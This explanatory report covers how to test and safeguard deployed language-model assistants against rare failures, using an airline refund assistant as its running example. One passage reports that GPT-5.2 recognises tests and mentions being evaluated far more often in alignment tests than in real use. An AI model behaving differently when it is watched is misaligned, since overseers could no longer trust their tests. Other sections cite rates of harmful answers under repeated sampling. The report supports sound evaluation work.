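In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation. US law exempts certain decision-support software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency now also doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

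That exemption doesn't extend to software that advises patients. So a medication adviser that shows a doctor its sources might avoid FDA review, while one that gives the same answer to a patient at home would probably need it. The law treats the doctor's ability to check the sources as a safeguard, even though a busy doctor may not check them.

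## Why tests before release miss rare bad outputs

Suppose the airline will accept one misquoted refund in 1,000 conversations. Before launch, it tests its assistant on 3,000 conversations and finds no errors. The true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 100 misquoted refunds in the first month.

### What a clean test proves

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, it passes one test with probability 1 − p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, we can set that probability to 5%:

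(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an assistant passes all n tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because an assistant with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 100,000 conversations at that rate |
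|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

To show that the medication adviser fails less than once in 56,000 conversations, its maker would need about 168,000 test conversations without a failure. A single failure in n test conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule gives only an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. An airline that has run 300 tests without a failure can't rule out 1,000 failures a month, but it has no reason to expect that many.

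The rule also holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the airline writes 300 questions and runs each one ten times. If the assistant always fails on bookings that include an infant, all ten runs of a question will end the same way. For failures of that kind, the airline has effectively run 300 tests, so the bound is 1 in 100.

The people who mark the tests must also notice the failures. If they catch only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Finally, the test requests must be a fair sample of what customers will ask, which is the hardest condition to meet.

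### Two warnings from 1993

Two papers from 1993 used similar arithmetic to argue that testing could not prove software safe enough to fly an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

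Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight computer. A customer may spend ten minutes on a conversation, but the airline could run thousands of simulated conversations at once and finish three million in days.

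The airline would then have to mark the test conversations. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. At two minutes per conversation, staff would need 100 hours to mark 3,000 tests. Marking three million would take 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work for one person, so the airline would have to leave most of the marking to software, which also makes mistakes.

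Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further period t after running for a period t₀ without failing is:

t₀ / (t + t₀)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 3,000 clean conversations the airline would have even odds of seeing a failure within the next 3,000, which it handles in less than a day. Its chance of getting through a month of 100,000 conversations without a failure would be 3,000/103,000, or about 3%.

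Someone with good reason to trust the system would give better odds. But Littlewood and Strigini argued that this trust needs evidence too, and that a developer's past successes usually justify only modest claims about its next product.

Finding and fixing faults gets harder as testing continues, because testing tends to find the common faults first and leave the rare ones. In data from one command and control system, reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 took 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

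A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the airline catches the invented sixty-day window in testing and adds a line about volcanoes to the system prompt, it can't simply count its earlier clean tests toward the new total, because they were run with the old prompt.

### When test requests differ from real ones

Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Both problems apply to chatbots. The airline's testers will probably write clear questions about one issue each, while its customers will mention a broken suitcase, a missed connection and a sick child in the same message.

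*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The gap was almost the same on a measure of meaning. Some gap is expected because the benchmarks imitate attempts to misuse a model, and according to the paper, they might resemble real attacks. But a model that passes them could still fail on ordinary requests, unless someone can show that results on the two are linked.

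Users' requests also change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that performance after deployment tended to be worse where users' prompts had shifted away from the examples used to train the model to follow instructions. This is a correlation, but it fits what an airline would expect if it tested its assistant in a quiet February and then faced an airport strike in July.

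Models can also often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Spotting a test when asked doesn't mean that a model behaves differently in one. But GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 27% of one set of alignment tests and only 0.018% of real conversations, so the risk that it behaves differently when tested is worth taking seriously.

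Even a representative test may be too small to separate good models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on school maths problems with many possible variations and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the failures. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4. If one model fails 25 times in 100,000 and another fails 60 times, they would average 0.75 and 1.8 errors on a test of 3,000 questions, so the worse model could easily score higher.

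### Forecasting from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was good or bad. If the assistant invents a refund window in 3% of its answers to the volcano question, a single run will probably look fine, and the airline won't learn how close it came to a failure.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use this missing information. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. The volcano question would have an elicitation probability of 3% for invented windows. Most requests have a probability close to zero, so much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest probabilities.

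The researchers wanted to forecast how high those values would get among many more requests than they had tested. They first converted each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other unusually large values. It predicts that the highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

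ln(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that only one request in n exceeds. The researchers found a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. Rearranging the formula gives the forecast for a larger n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints this line with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above.)

The forecast is easier to follow with elicitation probabilities written as powers of ten. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the airline tests 1,000 questions. One question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has gone from −4 to −3, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast exponent is −2.25 for one question in 10,000 and about −1.69 for one in 100,000.

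| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

The airline would expect the riskiest question it gets in a month to have about a 2% chance of a bad answer, even though no question it tested had a chance above about 0.1%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were that close.

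The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the results instead of only the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands. In many of those misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both tiny, so even a huge ratio between them makes little practical difference. In most of these experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

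A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. In three of four cases, the forecasting method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes future requests will have the same mix as the test requests. Jones and colleagues studied only the increase in volume and left changes in the mix to later research. They suggest using past traffic or a small beta test to get a realistic sample. The airline's forecast would therefore be useful if its 1,000 questions came from real customers, but much less useful if the marketing team wrote them.

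### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often rare answers appear when someone keeps asking. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. Each model gave one answer by greedy decoding and 10,000 answers at temperature 1. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

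| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, Llama-3.1 8B would have given a harmful answer to about five of the 313 requests. With enough attempts, it gave one to about 232. Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to the same number of requests when tested once, but to fewer when tested many times, so testing one answer per request couldn't show which model was riskier.

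The 74% doesn't mean the model is usually unsafe. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. This cumulative risk matters to a company that receives the same request thousands of times.

Mistakes by the judge could also inflate these figures, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make them. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The much lower results for Phi-4 and Olmo-3 suggest that false alarms can't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge was less accurate on Llama's answers. But testing for failures that occur once in 10,000 answers requires a judge with a false-alarm rate well below that.

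### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and even that many are too few to measure failures that happen once in a million times. Importance sampling is a way to study rare events with fewer samples. A pollster who wants to know about a small group of voters can interview more of them than their share of the population, then give each of those interviews less weight in the total. Angell and colleagues similarly altered a model to give harmful answers more often, then gave each harmful answer less weight.

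Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k answers from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is:

(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it once in 10. Each bad answer from the altered model has a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 attempts, the altered model would give about 50 bad answers. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. In 500 attempts with the original model, the airline would probably have seen no bad answers.

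With this method, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from ordinary sampling. They also used it to measure hallucination and sycophancy in response to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most when these failures were rare.

The main danger is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original assistant sometimes invents a refund window and sometimes invents a compensation payment, but the altered one almost always invents the window. Most estimates would then be too low, because their samples would include no invented payments. Occasionally a sample would include one, and its very large weight would make the estimate far too high.

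To estimate how often a model produces rare outputs, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained an altered version to fail more often while limiting how far it drifted from the original. They studied events as rare as one in a billion. For some types of event rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough, typically within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs on GPT-2. They tested only GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both tiny by current standards, and chose events whose true probabilities they could check. A failure such as an agent deleting a database would be much harder to study.

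Both methods need access to the model's parameters, so an airline that rents its model can't use them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that cause progressively worse behaviour, while tracking how rare those prompts are. This method doesn't need the parameters, so they could study GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it took as few as 200 test prompts. But they built the prompts from random numbers, and they caution that their results don't estimate how often failures occur in real use. They also studied only excessively long or repetitive answers.

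### How rewording changes the estimates

A precise estimate for one request may not hold when the next customer words the request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

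That example compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, so it exaggerates the typical effect. It still matters for rare failures, because the worst versions may account for most of them. If one version in 25 fails 19% of the time and the others almost never fail, the average failure rate is 0.76%, and a tester who tried only the original would underestimate it by a factor of thousands.

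Testing several wordings of a request can help forecast risk. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risk among the other 70%. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. The airline would face a harder problem, because its customers will raise subjects its testers never thought of.

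### Replaying old conversations

A company that already has customers can test a new model on their past requests. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then stopped changing their marking instructions so that they could mark real conversations the same way after release.

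OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors, such as the one for calculator hacking, were roughly ten times larger. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

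Deployment Simulation was also good at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases that both methods covered and in which the failure rate changed by at least half, Deployment Simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the usual test 7 times. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for Deployment Simulation's accuracy is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100%. Among all tracked failures with changes that large, including kinds the usual test doesn't cover, Deployment Simulation was right 84% of the time.

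Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which kept the mix of requests the same. The failure rates still differed from the real ones. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

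Tools are the hardest part to simulate. An airline can't let an untested assistant cancel real bookings to see whether it makes mistakes. OpenAI had the same problem with its programming agents, so it used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and examples of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The airline could get a similar benefit more simply by connecting its assistant to a copy of the booking system.

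A replay can find only failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate the method can detect at about 1 in 200,000 messages. If the refund desk's 100,000 monthly conversations contain five customer messages each, a failure slightly rarer than that could happen two or three times a month. A service that answers a billion messages a day could have about 5,000 such failures daily. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a supplement to deliberate attacks and other targeted tests.

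The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but a refund can go wrong over several messages. If the new assistant asks a question that the old one didn't, the recorded conversation contains no answer.

### Testing a new service without past traffic

An airline launching its first assistant has no old chatbot conversations to replay. In a follow-up study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT use.

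The public data worked better than its age would suggest. The forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. By the rule of three, the sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of including at least one failure of a kind that occurs three times in 100,000.

The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure that the researchers associated with agents than for the rest. These six include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and false claims about completed work, which are all risks for the refund desk. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, few involve tools, and about 3% consist of only a greeting.

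Public conversations could still help the airline narrow its choice of model. In the main study, Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less often. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a first screen but not for a final choice. WildChat also can't show whether either model handles the airline's €40 fee correctly.

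To test the assistant on realistic requests, the airline could use emails and chats that customers have already sent to its human staff. It could remove personal details, stop each exchange after a customer's message and have the assistant write the next reply. These messages would be much closer to the requests the assistant will receive than anything testers could invent. They wouldn't match perfectly, because people may write differently to a chatbot and some customers who would try one at 3 a.m. would never have emailed.

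The airline could then open the service to a small share of customers and check every conversation. If it starts with 1,000 customers after 3,000 representative tests without a failure, a failure rate at the upper bound would produce about one bad conversation. After 30,000 real conversations without a failure, the bound falls to 1 in 10,000, and the airline could open the service to everyone and expect at most about ten failures a month. Checking those 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take staff about 1,000 hours. If the provider replaced the model halfway through, staff would have to redo much of that work.

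## How far filters, fixed outputs and human review prevent failures

Testing lets the airline estimate how often its assistant will fail, but it doesn't stop those failures from reaching customers. Safeguards range from strict ones that limit what the assistant can output to loose ones that only limit how long a failure lasts. The stricter ones generally give firmer guarantees but take away more of the flexibility that made a generative model attractive.

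### Approved answers and coded rules

In the strictest design that still uses a language model, the model reads the customer's message but doesn't write the reply. Airline staff write perhaps forty replies in advance, with blanks for dates and amounts. The model picks one, and ordinary code fills in the blanks.

For the customer who paid €210 for her flight to Lisbon, the model would output only the number of the reply about cancelling after 24 hours. The code would retrieve her payment date of nine days ago from her booking, subtract €40 from the fare and write €170 in the blank. It would do the same calculation for every customer, however busy the servers were.

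Code can also enforce permissions. Before cancelling a booking, it can check that the booking belongs to the logged-in user and that the user has pressed a button to confirm. A system prompt that tells the assistant to get consent only makes it more likely to ask.

As with a classifier, customers read only approved wording, and the amounts are right as long as the code and the booking data are right. But the model can still pick the wrong reply. If the customer mentions her operation and the model picks the ordinary voucher reply, the code will correctly calculate €170 for someone the airline wanted to pass to its staff. The list also needs a reply that hands the customer over to staff when nothing else fits, or the model will have to answer the volcano question with a reply meant for something else.

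Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, argue for more designs of this kind. They call worked examples, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning "palliatives" because these make errors less likely without ruling them out. They propose a scripting language in which programmers fix the structure of an exchange and the model fills in parts of it. They admit that this may look like a return to older, form-filling virtual assistants, but they expect today's models to understand users much better. Their paper is a plan for future research, so it doesn't show how well such a system would work.

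### Constrained decoding

A model asked for a reply number might write "Reply 7 seems best" instead of "7", which the code could fail to read. Constrained decoding prevents this by controlling which tokens the software can pick. It also works for longer outputs, such as a refund form that another program will process:

1. The developer writes a schema, which describes the form. It might require an outcome, which must be "voucher", "refund" or "staff", and an amount, which must be a number.
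2. The software turns the schema into a finite-state machine, a map of which tokens can come next at each point in the form.
3. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 100%.
5. It picks a token, moves to the next point on the map and repeats until the form is complete.

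In the earlier temperature example, this schema would rule out "credit", raising "voucher" from 67% to 73% and "refund" from 24% to 27%. The form could no longer contain an invalid word, but it would be slightly more likely to contain "refund", which is wrong for anyone owed only a voucher.

A form that gives the Lisbon customer a €210 voucher also satisfies the schema, although the right amount is €170. The schema can require a positive number, but it can't check that number against what she paid minus the fee. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes this as output with valid syntax that breaks a business rule. The failure is silent because the form doesn't trigger an error in the program that receives it.

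Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested how often output in the required format is also correct. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema for the answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 82.5% of the values were right, and every value was right in only 48.6% of the outputs. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". Other errors were real and hard to spot. In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model entered 25 to 35.

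Those models received the schema only as an instruction. When Singh and colleagues enforced it for three models on meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that enforcing the schema for tool calls changed accuracy by 0.0 points for Llama and Mistral models, which already wrote every call in a valid format.

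Constraints can also make a model worse. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), they helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the large model Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. *ExtractBench* (2026) suggests one reason accuracy can fall on complicated forms. A constrained model has to follow the full structure even when it gets stuck and could otherwise skip a field or leave it empty. The airline's form should therefore include a value such as "staff" for cases the model can't settle, and the airline should test its chosen model with the constraint switched on.

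### The arithmetic of filters

A filter lets the model write freely, then blocks any answer it classifies as unacceptable. Suppose 100 of the airline's 100,000 monthly answers are bad, and the filter catches 95% of the bad ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Delivered | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only about 9% of the answers the filter blocks are bad, because good answers outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. For at least half of them to be bad, the filter could wrongly block at most about 1 good answer in 1,000.

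This filter may still be worth having. In the earlier cost example, 90% of the refund assistant's bad answers did harm, at an average of €100 each, so stopping 95 of them saves about €8,550 a month. If staff take over all 1,094 blocked conversations, the airline saves money as long as each one costs less than about €8, which makes the filter a marginal purchase. For the medication adviser, where half the bad answers did harm at an average of €10,000, the same filter and false alarms give a limit of about €434, so the filter is clearly worth buying.

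Uber uses a filter to keep its customer-facing agents within their roles. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how it checks each request before the agent sees it and each reply before the customer does. They tested several versions on messages to and from four kinds of assistant, including a travel assistant and a banking one:

| What the filter had to work with | Off-topic messages caught | All unacceptable messages missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
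|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of forbidden requests | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| List of permitted requests, revised once | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Both lists | 96.8% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden requests did badly because nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't discuss. It caught most attacks but few ordinary off-topic requests. Adding it to the list of permitted requests caught slightly more unwanted requests but more than doubled the number of legitimate messages blocked.

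Pal and colleagues report that, in live use, the filter wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and misses less than 2% of unacceptable ones. If 1,000 of the airline's 100,000 conversations were off-topic, a filter with error rates of 1% and 2% would block 990 legitimate conversations and miss 20 off-topic ones.

The filter also blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a legitimate request with an unacceptable one. A customer who asks for a refund and mentions chest pain might get no help with either, so the airline's message for blocked requests should say where to get urgent medical help.

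General safety filters also raise false alarms. Versions of the filter in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests from real traffic, and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies. At the 2.3% rate, a filter would wrongly block 2,300 of 100,000 harmless replies.

Customers have to wait while a filter runs, which limits the choice of filter. Uber wanted each check to take under a tenth of a second at least 90% of the time. The fastest model it tried approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, so it chose a slightly slower one that approved at least 99%.

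### Why a filter can miss the same errors as the model

The 95% in the example is an average, and the errors a filter misses may be the ones that matter most. An invented sixty-day refund window is on-topic and polite, so a filter that checks only scope and safety would let it through. A filter that checks facts might also miss it if the filter is another language model trained on similar text, because both models would rate the window as plausible.

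In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error on checkers that score each claim in an answer. They replaced some of the true claims with false ones that a model judged it might have written itself. As the share of these false claims rose, the filtered answers became much less accurate, because the checkers couldn't reliably tell the false claims from the true ones.

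Chen and colleagues found that small models trained only to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat larger, general-purpose language models at that task, and one of them used less than a hundredth of the computing power. The airline could use such a model to check each answer against its refund policy. This would help with the invented refund window, but only if the policy was complete and the software retrieved the right page.

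Theoretical work also suggests that no filter much cheaper to run than the model itself can catch every harmful output in every case.

### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

The software can estimate how confident the model is, instead of judging whether an answer is bad, and send the customer to staff when confidence is low. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. If ten answers to the volcano question give six different refund windows, the assistant shouldn't send any of them.

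The airline still has to decide how much disagreement to accept. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set the threshold using calibration data, a collection of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the n answers the model would give and the w of those that are wrong. They then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate:

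upper bound = w/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The method uses the threshold that lets the model answer most often, among those whose upper bound is within the chosen limit.

Suppose the airline wants at most 5% of the assistant's answers to be wrong. At one threshold, the assistant answers 1,500 calibration questions and gets 45 wrong, which is 3%. With δ at 5%, the formula adds 3.2 points, so the upper bound is 6.2% and the threshold fails. A more exact method, which Dong and Shinnou also use, gives an upper bound of about 3.8%, so the same threshold passes. If the airline compares many thresholds, it needs a smaller δ for each, because a bad one could otherwise pass by luck.

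Dong and Shinnou tested the method on trivia questions with small open-weight models. Without abstention, Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of the questions wrong and Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% wrong. With the more exact bound, they could answer these shares of the questions:

| Limit on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 24% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 52% |
| 15% | 100% | 85% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |

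Even the 24% figure is optimistic. In 34 of 100 random splits of the data, no threshold met the 5% limit for the smaller model. In those cases the method reports that the limit is unattainable, which is at least useful to know before launch.

The refund desk would need a much lower limit, such as 1 wrong answer in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this limit takes about 3,000 answered calibration questions without an error. A stronger model would be more likely to answer them all correctly, but the airline would still need as many questions.

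### Conformal methods and what breaks their guarantee

Conformal methods also use calibration data to turn a rough score into a guarantee. Chen and colleagues studied one that deletes doubtful claims instead of withholding the whole answer. It splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a cut-off.

To set the cut-off, the airline could take 99 past questions and find, for each, the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim from the assistant's answer. It would then sort these 99 cut-offs and use the 90th lowest. If the next customer's question is like the others, the lowest cut-off that would work for it is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 99, so there is at least a 90% chance that the chosen cut-off will leave only true claims in the answer.

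An empty answer also meets that guarantee. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers with too little content to be useful. Deleting claims can also mislead readers in ways the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, a filter might keep "You will get a voucher for the fare" but delete "minus a €40 fee".

All these guarantees depend mainly on exchangeability, which means that future cases must resemble the calibration cases so closely that shuffling them together would make no difference. A strike, a new fare policy or an update to the model would break this condition. Chen and colleagues broke it deliberately by calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering the output of other models. Accuracy sometimes fell below the promised level, most clearly on maths problems. When they added false claims to the calibration data as well as the test data, the guarantee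 could hold again, but the filter left many more answers empty.

A guarantee also covers an average over all requests, so an assistant that gets 1% of its answers wrong could still get every booking with an infant wrong. And the percentage can mean two different things, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out. Some methods limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant doesn't answer. An assistant that answers only 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 5% limit of this kind, even though half of the answers its customers receive are false. An airline should ask for a limit on wrong answers as a share of the answers given.

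A model can also be consistently wrong. If the assistant invents the same sixty-day window all ten times, the software will treat the answer as high-confidence.

### People who accept wrong advice

An airline could have its staff approve every reply, but people tend to accept automated recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them. Psychologists call this automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received unaltered advice. For the others, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the others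 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since the average includes three cases without planted errors, the effect on the three with errors was probably larger than it suggests.

Experience makes human reviewers less likely to accept an AI's errors, but it doesn't make them reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. A refund reviewer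 might have even more reason to trust one, after seeing hundreds of correct replies before the first bad one.

Members of the public behave similarly. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot, without telling them that it would sometimes give confident wrong answers (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People who opened the chat followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. When wrong advice was available, participants solved about 31% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

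These experiments all used planted errors, far more than a good system would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that doctors would notice a rare error.

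Reviewing all 100,000 replies at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 21 people. If these reviewers accepted bad replies as often as the puzzle-solvers did, 80 of the 100 bad replies would still reach customers. Reviewers who have the refund policy to hand should do better, but paying them would use up most of the airline's savings.

Better tools can make review more effective. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's advice, again with planted errors in half the cases. Some also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, averaged across three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though with so few doctors the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4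 to 13.9 points.

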